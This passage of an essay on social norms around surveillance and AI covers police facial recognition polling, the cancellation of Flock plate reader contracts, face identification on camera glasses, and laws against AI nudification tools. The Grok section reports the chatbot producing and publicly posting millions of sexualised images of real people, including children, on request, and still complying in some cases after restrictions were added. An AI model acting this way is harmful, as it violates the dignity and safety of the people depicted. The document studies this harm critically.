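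More people thought it was always or usually acceptable to search stored images for a suspect (81%) than to scan faces live (59%). Most people approved of live cameras at airports (81%) and on high streets (61%), but only 37% approved of them on residential streets. Live scanning in high-crime areas was always or usually acceptable to 79% of people, compared with about 36% for low-crime areas. Support ranged from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all.

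Even among the 306 people who said police should never use live scanning to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when the survey asked about specific crimes. That position is probably closer to the EU's rules than to a complete ban.

Many people also don't know what the law is. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults, carried out with Liberty, which found "significant gaps in awareness" of how little regulation there was. Someone who supports the cameras because they assume Parliament has set strict limits might change their mind on learning that it hasn't. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* reports a July 2026 poll, which Liberty commissioned, in which 41% said police should use facial recognition only once laws were in place. More people opposed than supported scanning high streets when there was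 no imminent threat. Liberty chose the questions, so the results aren't directly comparable with the Home Office's figures, but people can support the technology and object to how police now use it without contradicting themselves.

Familiarity may partly explain why stored-image searches are more popular. In focus groups for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, participants often said such searches "felt no different" from what they assumed police already did with security footage. They seem to have judged the new practice by the most similar old one, as Nissenbaum would expect. It is harder to find an old practice that resembles checking everyone on a street against a watchlist.

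### Why some bans gave way

Habituation is an unlikely reason for the early reversals, although people may have changed their minds about facial recognition. Virginia replaced its ban after one year and New Orleans after 19 months. Local police couldn't openly use the technology while the bans were in force, so residents had little chance to get used to it. They might have become more relaxed through unlocking their phones with their faces, as Hartzog and colleagues would predict, but national polls don't show a clear trend in favour of police use. San Francisco's 2024 vote is weak evidence too, because Proposition E combined several police powers in a single yes-or-no question.

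Crime and lobbying explain the timing much better. Police in New Orleans pointed to homicides, California's legislators were worried about theft, and companies helped write Virginia's replacement law. The Home Office survey suggests that support for live scanning depends heavily on how dangerous people think a place is. Someone who opposed cameras in 2020 and accepted them in 2022 might have become more afraid of crime without changing their view of privacy. But crime can't be the whole explanation, because it rose in much of the country, and Oakland and Minneapolis seem to have kept their bans.

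The bans may also have come before most people had a settled opinion. Councils passed nearly all of them within about two years, often unanimously and at the height of public anger with the police. Even in late 2021, over a quarter of Americans told Pew they weren't sure about widespread police use. Politicians can more easily undo a law backed mainly by campaigners and a temporary majority when the mood changes, because few voters will punish them for it. Lobbying probably worked in Virginia partly for this reason. It may also help explain why there has been no comparable retreat on live scanning, which many more people object to.

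Fear of crime does not seem to be the only reason bans have lost support. Crime is down significantly in San Francisco, but 48 Hills reports that the mayor and most supervisors still support more surveillance. In Milwaukee, opposition to facial recognition grew while people were worried about federal watchlists of protesters and immigration lawyers. People may accept a search when local detectives are looking for a murderer, but be much less willing to accept it if they think the federal government could use the results.

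## Can pushback arrive after a technology has already spread?

American police used licence plate readers for about twenty years with little public opposition. Then, between the start of 2025 and October 2026, about 280 local governments ended their contracts for the readers. Many people mocked and shunned Google's camera glasses in 2013, but millions bought Meta's a decade later, and the objections returned in 2026.

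### One camera and a national network

A licence plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, and software converts the plate into text. In the simplest use, a computer checks the plate against a list of stolen or wanted cars and alerts an officer to a match. If the police keep records of the other cars, they can later look up where any of them was photographed.

The company Flock Safety made these records far more useful by pooling them. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) describes Flock's "National Lookup" database, which lets police search for a car well outside their own area. Sheriff's deputies in Texas used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley that put the network at more than 120,000 cameras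 in 49 states, scanning over 20 billion vehicles a month. That is about 70 scans a month for each of the country's roughly 285 million registered vehicles.

AI then changed what officers could search for. Flock's cameras record a car's make, model and colour, so an officer can look for a red pickup without knowing its plate. Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) describes software that predicts a driver's route, and "convoy analysis", which lists other cars recorded near a target's. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that police can also search Flock's cameras for people. He adds that Border Patrol uses AI to find "suspicious" driving patterns and pulls people over because of them. Police using the older readers generally started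 with a car they already had a reason to look for, whereas Border Patrol's software can pick out drivers nobody had suspected.

### How many places have left

The advocacy group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. According to TechSpot, 165 of them left in the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August, about four times as many as in July. Flock replied that it had gained about ten new city partnerships for every non-renewal that year, and that over 5,000 communities used its products.

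If the 5,000 are current customers, the 214 that left are about 4% of all that ever signed up. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing two cities over their plate readers, more recently counted 284 local governments that ended contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. That would be about 5.4% of all customers, past and present, or 4.5% if Flock serves 6,000 communities, a figure that the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty attributes to The Washington Post.

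The counts of 214 and 284 were compiled differently, so the difference between them doesn't show that 70 places had left since August. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, whereas the Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. The Institute for Justice also covers every brand of plate reader, and seems to count at least one city, Newburgh in New York, twice.

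A share of 4% or 5% is small, but most of these places left within a few months. Ninety departures in one month is about 1.8% of 5,000 customers, and at that rate Flock would lose roughly a fifth of its existing customers in a year. The pace may have slowed a little since then, because the Institute for Justice lists at least 59 places for September and 30 for the first three weeks of October. But by mid-November San Diego's council had voted unanimously to switch its cameras off, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Lamplight's automated tracker, *FlockWatch*, counted 47 places that ended or paused their use of Flock in the 30 days to early December. That count is less reliable because at least one entry seems to describe a decision from September.

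Flock's ratio of ten new customers to each non-renewal is hard to check because the company has not said how many customers it has gained. Ten for each of the 165 places that left would mean 1,650 new customers in eight months, about a third of all its customers. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, gave a lower ratio of seven to one in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Counting only non-renewals may also leave out many of the places that left, because 21 of the 30 on the Institute for Justice's list for October ended their contracts early.

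Even so, Flock may well have gained more customers than it lost, at least until August. The public could still have been turning against the cameras, because a police chief can often sign a contract before most residents have heard of it. New contracts therefore mainly show what police departments want. Cancellations are better evidence of public opinion because they tend to come after residents have complained to their council.

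### What set off the cancellations

Immigration enforcement was the main trigger at first. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) explains that many city officials learned only afterwards how widely they had been sharing data, and that federal agencies had searched it. Langley had denied having federal contracts, but in August 2025 Flock admitted running a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection. It ended the pilot, but audits of search records found that local officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for a search, apparently on behalf of federal agents.

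In Santa Cruz, California, council member Susie O'Hara was already unhappy about this when an immigration agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. O'Hara called the killing a turning point. Six days after it, the council voted to end a contract that was less than two years old.

Flock was also careless with its customers. Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 Flock cameras in October 2025, and a month later the company's technicians installed two more without telling the city. The City of Cambridge (2025) blamed a work order that should have been cancelled, and said the incident confirmed people's concerns about Flock.

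A series of stories then appeared about police officers using the cameras for their own purposes. By August 2026 The Washington Post had found about 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, many of them accused of tracking partners, former partners or relatives. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of various kinds. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees, four of them officers (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Savannah discovered the misuse through Flock's audit tool, so better monitoring may have added to the scandal by exposing more misuse.

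A city could cancel without having had a scandal of its own. Tempe, Arizona, audited its searches every month and found no misuse. Its mayor said the cameras had helped the police but thought the risk of misuse was too great, and the city switched them off in August 2026. Three hours later Cave Creek, a smaller and more Republican town nearby, did the same. Its officials mainly objected that they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once other agencies could search the data.

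Software errors led to wrongful stops. A Los Angeles inspector general alleged that police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). In Plymouth, Minnesota, four officers stopped a motoring journalist and his wife after tracking them for days. After Feder's city council voted to end the contract that September, Flock did not remove its cameras or reply to the city's letter, so the police chief had staff unplug them, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026).

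Some places dropped the cameras for reasons that had little to do with privacy. A county in Minnesota called them "easy money to cut", and one in Missouri cancelled because Flock's representatives missed a meeting. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August 2026, and Florida barred plate readers from its state highways three days later. Both governors are Republicans. Several towns in those states then dropped the cameras because they had lost the money or the roadside sites, so their decisions are better evidence of the governors' views than of local opinion.

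The financial and privacy reasons for ending a programme also overlap. A council that wants to save money can much more easily cut a programme that residents dislike, and a sheriff who has lost an argument about privacy may prefer to give the budget as the reason.

### Why cancellations can spread

Each place that leaves also makes the network a little less useful to everyone else. When Richmond, Virginia, announced it would let its contract expire, the mayor called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. If a suspect drives through five counties and three have taken down their cameras, an officer in one of the other two will learn much less from a search. The same effect helped Flock grow, since every new customer gave the others more to search.

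Flock's cameras are also easier to remove than police advisers had feared. Flock rents them out by subscription, so a council can get rid of them by ending a contract, without writing off equipment it has bought. Tempe's contract was worth only $80,000. Police oversight advice published in March by the City of Berkeley (2026) warned that a city has the most power over Flock before it signs, because the police soon come to depend on the system and switching becomes expensive. That worry is reasonable, and it resembles Tokson and Waldman's warning about waiting for a technology to settle.

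The cameras' visibility may also have helped opponents. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told NPR that people who learn what the cameras look like start noticing them everywhere. DeFlock, a volunteer group, puts them on a public map. In Helsinki and Montpellier, people gradually stopped noticing cameras they had known about from the start. Many Americans, by contrast, probably drove past plate readers for years and began noticing them only after learning what they were.

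Many communities have kept their cameras. Lee (2026), in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, contrasts Mountain View, California, which voted unanimously to drop them, with Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept them. There is a serious case for keeping them. Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find around 10,000 missing people in a year. Police also used them to track the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Flock's figures don't show how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras, but a council that removes them probably gives up some help with investigations.

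### Whether better rules would be enough

Flock announced new limits on 13 August 2026. It cut the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven, and said officers would have to enter a case code before each search. Cities would be able to limit outside agencies' searches of their data to certain types of crime, which would let them exclude immigration. Police departments have until 1 January 2027 to adopt the new safeguards. The ACLU thought the shorter period might be a step in the right direction but dismissed the rest as old ideas. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers, not judges, would still decide whom to search for.

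Earlier attempts at compromise had failed. Senator Ron Wyden negotiated protections for Oregon with Flock in July 2025, but by October he had concluded that abuse was "inevitable" and advised communities to reconsider having the cameras at all (Wyden, 2025). In Flagstaff, Arizona, the police cut data retention to 14 days and shared the data with only two local agencies. The mayor had hoped that stronger safeguards would be enough, but found that the community had lost trust in Flock, and the council ended the contract.

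Other cities objected to Flock more than to plate readers. Denver and Longmont, both in Colorado, signed with its competitors. Denver chose Axon, which also has large contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, something many residents might dislike. Englewood, a suburb of Denver, cancelled Flock and rejected Axon too. Tempe said it would not look for a replacement.

### From Google Glass to Ray-Bans

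In 2013, Google began selling Glass to selected customers for $1,500. Glass was a pair of spectacle frames with a small screen above the right eye and a camera facing forwards. A Seattle bar banned it before it went on sale, other bars and cinemas followed, and people started calling its wearers "Glassholes". Google refused to allow facial recognition apps on it and, in 2014, publicly advised wearers not to be creepy or rude. It stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015, although a version for businesses lasted until 2023.

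Privacy was only one of the product's problems. Glass was also expensive and looked odd, and most people had little use for it. If it had cost $300 and been useful, the mockery might not have stopped it.

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses are much cheaper than Google Glass was and look like ordinary sunglasses. Wearers use them to take pictures, listen to music and ask an AI assistant about what they are looking at. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it had sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. A casual observer might conclude that the public had got used to cameras on faces since Glass.

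But as with Ring doorbells, sales don't show what the people in front of the camera think. Ray-Bans are also harder to object to, because a stranger may not notice the camera. A small light comes on during recording, but it is easy to miss in sunlight and some owners have disabled it. Phones have probably made people more relaxed about being filmed in public, but someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, which gives others a chance to turn away or complain.

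### Putting a name to a face

In October 2024, two Harvard students showed that these glasses could be used to identify strangers. Their program sent video from a pair of Ray-Bans to a face search engine, and within a minute or so it could often find a stranger's name, and sometimes their address. It worked with unmodified glasses, which had been sold as a camera and voice assistant. The students did not release the program.

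In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a similar feature, called "Name Tag" internally. One option was to identify only people the wearer was connected to on Meta's services, and another was to include strangers with public accounts. An internal document suggested launching it at a time of political turmoil, when campaign groups would be busy with other things. This suggests that the writer did not think the public had got used to the idea.

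Early that June, researchers found facial recognition code in the glasses' phone app, and WIRED reported that it was already on millions of phones. Meta removed it within days, according to Quintin and Alajaji (2026) in *VICTORY*, a post on the EFF's website. Meta had not launched the feature, so the outcry stopped something people expected but had not experienced. A company can also put code back in a later update. In September, Norway proposed a restriction. By October, regulators in Australia, Europe and the United States were moving from warnings to restrictions on smart glasses, according to Kimery (2026) in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*.

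Measures called bans vary widely in strength. Parvez (2026), in *Some places have already banned AI glasses*, mentions courtrooms, schools and theatres, each of which controls only its own premises. The table compares their bans with the Norwegian proposal and with older laws that could apply to face identification.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy act and the EU's GDPR | Law | Collecting or using face scans without consent, with some exceptions; wearing camera glasses stays legal |
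| Bans in some courtrooms | Court rules or orders, which judges can enforce | Glasses inside the court |
| Bans in some schools | School rules | Glasses on school premises |
| Bans in some theatres | House rules | Glasses inside the building; staff can ask wearers to leave |
| Norway's restriction of September 2026 | Proposal | Nothing until it becomes law |

The bans on wearing camera glasses are therefore mostly local, much like the beach bans on the Kodak, while the broader laws deal with face identification. Together they look like the start of a settlement in which people may wear the glasses in most places, but companies need permission to identify the people the wearer looks at.

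Blind and visually impaired people have the most to lose from badly written rules. The glasses can read a menu or a letter aloud, or describe a room. Wearers can also use a service called Be My Eyes to ask a sighted volunteer to look through the camera, which leaves both hands free for a cane and a shopping bag. Face identification could tell blind people which of their friends had just walked in, as sighted people can see at a glance. According to The New York Times, Meta considered offering Name Tag first at a conference for blind people. This would have reached people who could benefit from the feature, and also made it awkward to criticise.

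A theatre could reasonably make an exception for blind visitors, and a legislature could allow glasses to recognise people who had agreed to it. A blind man could then find his sister in a crowded café without the glasses naming everyone else. He would still be at some disadvantage, because the glasses could not identify a colleague who had not agreed.

### An old device with a new use

In Castro and McQuinn's panic cycle, concern fades as a technology spreads, but opposition to plate readers rose when there were already more than 100,000 of them. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told the Associated Press that the backlash was surprising because the technology wasn't new and other companies sold it too. Concern about camera glasses has followed the cycle more closely, at least among the people who wear them.

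Pushback against plate readers is weaker evidence against habituation than it first appears, because many drivers probably hadn't known that anyone was recording their journeys. One official in Eastpointe, Michigan, was "horrified" by what he found when he looked into the cameras his city already had. People like him hadn't had a chance to get used to the practice, and they objected only once they learned about it.

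Others knew about the cameras and had accepted them for a particular purpose, but objected to a new use. Santa Cruz's council had approved plate readers to help its own police, and turned against them when other agencies used the data for immigration searches. On Nissenbaum's account, this is a new flow of information, even though the cameras and number plates were the same. Meta's customers and their friends likewise put up with a camera in sunglasses, but many people objected as soon as it might be able to identify them.

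Once that happens, people may object to more than the new use. Flagstaff could have kept its cameras with sharing switched off, and Tempe had already stopped automatic sharing, but both cities decided to do without the cameras, perhaps because they didn't trust the limits to last. A resident who believes any stored record will eventually reach immigration agents has good reason to oppose the cameras themselves, even if they don't mind police looking for stolen cars.

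Flock's new safeguards, which become compulsory in January 2027, could show how much of the opposition is about particular uses. If cancellations then fall sharply, most councils were probably objecting to the sharing and the misuse. If councils keep leaving at the same rate and don't buy replacements from Axon or anyone else, that would suggest they no longer want a record of where everyone drives, no matter who is allowed to search it.

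## Are AI-made sexual images of real people becoming normal or becoming a crime?

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Hardly anyone defends using them on someone who hasn't agreed to it, whereas most people accept some uses of plate readers and camera glasses and argue mainly about the limits. Since 2023, legislators in Britain, the United States and the European Union have passed laws against the images or the tools, often with almost no opposition. Yet the most popular nudification sites got more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

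### What the tools changed

Faking a sexual picture of a real person by hand, as a photographer did in 1888, took skill and time. Editing software made it easier, and with AI it takes almost no effort. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that the first few images are often free and that even children can use the tools.

Once sexual images are free to make, people can make them of anyone. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how a niche, laborious practice became widely available and began to affect people who weren't famous, often at school or work. One person can also make images of many people. Molly Kelley, a law student in Minnesota, learned that a family friend had made sexual images of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law (YAC News, *GOP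 Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media*, 2026).

Until recently, anyone who wanted to publish an AI-made sexual image of a real person had to find a tool, find a photograph, make the image in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, argue that building a chatbot into a social network reduced these four steps to one, because a user could request an image in a public thread and the chatbot could make and publish it there.

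### The Grok episode

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI let its chatbot Grok edit images on X, Musk's social network. Users began asking it to sexualise other people's photos, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and extrapolated from it. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million images showed sexualised women.

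The two estimates differ partly because the CCDH also counted men and children. Its definition of "sexualised" was broad and included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Some of those people may have asked for the pictures or not minded them. Musk, for example, reposted images of himself in a bikini. But even if only one in ten of the three million images showed someone who would have objected, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

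Governments reacted within days. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, though xAI's separate Grok app reportedly still produced images of people undressed. Some countries lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures (OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026)). The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

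The restrictions probably helped, but they didn't end the practice. Fontana and colleagues analysed about 50,000 public conversations from five weeks in February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Such images kept appearing throughout the five weeks. The 3% isn't comparable with the CCDH's figure of 65%, because the CCDH counted every sexualised image, whoever had asked for it. About four in five of the people depicted looked feminine. The study also classed almost a quarter as private individuals, but that figure is rough because the AI model that sorted people by their public role was right only about half the time.

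### Publishing, making and supplying the tool

The earliest of these laws punish people who share the images. Later ones also cover people who make them, and the newest are aimed at companies that supply the tools.

| Law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing real or faked intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force: the offence since May 2025, the removal duty since May 2026 |
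| US DEFIANCE Act | Would let victims of faked images sue in federal court | Passed the Senate in January 2026; no vote in the House |
| Offences in England and Wales | Sharing a faked intimate image without consent, and making or requesting one | In force: sharing since January 2024, making since early 2026 |
| Denmark's likeness right | Would let people object to realistic imitations of their face, body or voice | Proposed in 2025 |
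| Minnesota's ban | Companies that let users create realistic nudity from a photograph of an identifiable person | On hold since October 2026 |
| EU ban | Supplying AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act covers publication, so someone who makes an image and keeps it private doesn't break it. It also leaves victims to find and report the images. The 48-hour removal deadline should still help people like Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl who spent eight and a half months trying to get pictures of herself removed from Snapchat. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain now also has a 48-hour deadline, while EU law sets no fixed limit.

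The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, but House leaders have not scheduled a vote. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the House passes it first.

In England and Wales, Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create a faked intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought the offence into force after the Grok episode. Denmark's government has instead proposed adding a right over one's likeness to copyright law. This right would go further than the early American likeness statutes, which mostly dealt with advertising.

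The EU put its ban into the AI Act, the same law that restricts live facial recognition. Köver explains that the ban applies to general image generators as well as dedicated nudification tools, but exempts systems with adequate technical safeguards against such images. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model becomes legally responsible for the altered version. The maximum fine is 35 million euros, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED.

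### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban

Minnesota's law, the first of its kind in the United States, bars companies from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photograph didn't show. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $500,000. Only one state legislator voted against the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

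News reports from August to October 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether Minnesota's law is in force, because courts ruled three times on whether to block it. xAI sued on 27 July. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, so the law took effect the next day. Frank refused a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court granted one on 2 October. The law has been on hold since then while xAI's appeal continues.

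None of these rulings settled whether the ban is constitutional. Frank relied mainly on the company's delay in suing, and the appeals court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order.

xAI argues that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, and the US Justice Department has supported its challenge. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who is no admirer of Musk and accepts that the state has good reason to act, thinks the company is right that the law is too broad. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and it applies even when the person in the picture has consented. Masnick quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who points out that if she uploaded a photograph of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by doing so. xAI adds that the law covers shirtless men, medical illustrations, political parody and pictures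 that nobody ever shares.

Minnesota's legislators had a model for a narrower law. In 2020, the state's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images, partly because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and exempted protected speech such as journalism. Masnick worries that if judges strike down the new law for lacking these limits, people will wrongly conclude that the courts approve of the apps.

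Frank saw the ban as "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports the judge's observation that even xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. The argument is therefore about how to write the ban. Tewson's example is hard to answer, but Minnesota could probably fix the problem by adding a consent requirement, as the EU did.

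But a consent requirement is difficult to enforce against a tool, because there is no easy way to check whether the woman in a photograph consented. A site can simply ask the user to tick a box saying she did.

### Nine of the ten most visited sites

On the morning the EU ban took effect, Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

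Mantzarlis and Shultz tested all ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person without her consent. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the woman without asking for payment, and six showed a fully nude result for free. The main safeguard they found was a checkbox or pop-up warning asking users to confirm that they had consent. According to Bot Mutiny, Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

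The test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because the woman in the picture didn't exist. A site might refuse a real person's photograph, though the researchers found no sign that these would. So they want regulators either to see how the sites process pictures or to have a legal way to test them with photographs that real people have donated.

An audit on the first day is also weak evidence of how well the ban will work in the long run, because regulators had not had time to act. Enforcement may be slow, because it falls to national authorities, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed theirs. Eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU, so regulators may struggle to collect fines from their owners. Regulators would probably have more success with the mainstream companies that keep the sites running. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on firms such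 as Google and Cloudflare, which have offices in Europe and a good deal to lose.

Apple and Google could also do a lot to limit these tools through their app stores. Researchers using accounts registered to 13-year-olds downloaded 135 nudification apps from the two stores. WIRED later reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that posed as everyday tools, such as pet photo editors and workout apps, and hid sexual image generators inside. Apple removed 19 of the apps and, in October 2026, explicitly banned apps disguised this way, but Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, points out that Apple's existing rules already prohibited them.

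Sherman, who campaigns against nudification apps, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from them. Because the estimate includes Grok among these apps, much of the money must have come from people who used Grok for something else.

### Whether the laws have reduced the number of images

The best study of an earlier law, the Take It Down Act, found no reduction in sexual deepfakes on the forums it examined. The House passed the act in spring 2025, and within a week one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used activity in the ordinary pornography sections of three other forums to estimate how active their deepfake sections would have been without these events. On all three forums, people posted or requested more faked images than expected, and the increase lasted. Some of these users had probably moved from the site that closed.

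On one forum the increase began before the House vote, so something else must have contributed to it. The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours, so it can't show whether that requirement works. It does show that the passage of a law and the loss of a major site didn't scare people off.

Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments across the EU. The search linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Members from countries with laws against sexual deepfakes were no less likely to be among them, perhaps partly because national laws can do little about foreign websites. The laws may still have done some good, since countries where the problem was already serious may have been more likely to pass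 them, which would hide any benefit in this comparison.

"Linked" covers more than finished images. In a later search for members of the European Parliament, Shultz and colleagues linked 50 to deepfake pornography but found live images of only eight, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. The rest mostly appeared in requests or old search results. Women in politics have to put up with all of this, but anyone who reads only the headline figure could easily overestimate how many images were online.

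The reported number of US congresswomen depicted in sexual deepfakes has risen sharply, but it's hard to say how much of the rise is real. Researchers found deepfakes of 25 congresswomen in December 2024. In November 2026, Paris Hilton, who campaigns for the DEFIANCE Act, told House leaders that her team had found 83. The earlier study searched only 11 websites, and a wider search at the time would have found more victims.

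Enforcement seems to work when somebody tries it. Shortly before Shultz published the September audit, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight domains, which removed all the material the search had found on 19 of the politicians. Fontana and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment on X in which researchers reported intimate images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. X quickly took down the same kind of image when the researchers made a copyright complaint instead. X evidently could remove images when it had a strong legal reason to, which is an argument for the new 48-hour deadline and perhaps for Denmark's plan to use copyright law.

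### What people think of making, sharing and viewing

Most people strongly disapprove of these images, but not equally of everyone involved. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 American adults how they would feel about somebody making a deepfake of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making the deepfake and opposed sharing it even more, particularly if it showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for such images.

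Similarly, none of the legal measures in the table would punish someone just for looking at a faked picture of an adult. If the norm weakens, it will probably weaken first for viewing. A man who would never make such an image of a colleague might still look at one of an actress and tell himself that the harm was already done.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents in every country considered AI-made sexual images of real people harmful, women more so than men. Men were more likely to have viewed or made the images and less inclined to treat them as a crime. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) reports that 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted making, sharing or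 threatening to share such images. In a country with 50 million adults, 1.8% would be 900,000 people. Some respondents presumably didn't admit what they had done, and others must be victims without knowing it.

Teenagers are an important group to watch because they are growing up with the tools. For *Deepfake Nudes and Young People* (2025), the child safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Respondents overwhelmingly saw the images as abuse that harms the person depicted. Among the teenagers surveyed, 10% knew a victim and 6% had been victims themselves.

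In another survey, of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, a far higher share, more than a third, said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent (Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*). The two figures can't both be right for the same population and kind of image, but the surveys may have covered different sorts of teenagers or described the images differently.

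### No sign yet that people mind less

None of these studies asked the same question about acceptability in different years, so they can't show whether people have begun to mind these images less. Thorn comes closest because it surveys about 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17 every year. In 2023, 11% said their peers had used AI to make nudes of other children. But that question is about what children do, and the percentage could rise while nearly all of them still thought it was wrong.

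The huge number of images doesn't show that the norm has weakened either, because a few people can make a great many. Fontana and colleagues found 1,526 cases on X, which came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for any image. Nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. When faking a picture took hours, many more people would have had to be willing to make them for the number to rise sharply. Now one person can make hundreds in an evening, so the total can grow even if everyone else disapproves more than before.

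Objection to AI-made sexual images of real people is still high and has led a growing number of places to outlaw them. But the practice has continued and probably spread, and people who do it run little risk of punishment. This is only partly the outcome that the opening section called prohibition.

People's willingness to ask for these images in public is the most worrying sign that the norm against them is weakening. On X, users asked where anyone could read the request, including the person in the photograph. But many users were probably anonymous, so they may not have expected their friends or employers to approve. Stronger evidence would be people making such images under their own names and keeping their jobs and friends. Other signs would be juries acquitting people who had clearly broken the law, or schools treating the images as a prank.

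A yearly survey that asked separately about making, sharing and viewing AI-made sexual images of real people could detect weakening disapproval earlier, particularly if it compared teenagers whose classmates make these images with those who have never come across any.

The number of reports from victims is a poor measure of whether people are getting used to these images, since people can stop complaining without minding any less. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), children under 13 were less likely than in past years to tell anyone or seek help in person after a sexual experience online, often because they feared shame and judgement.

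## How can these cases be used to forecast norms about AI?

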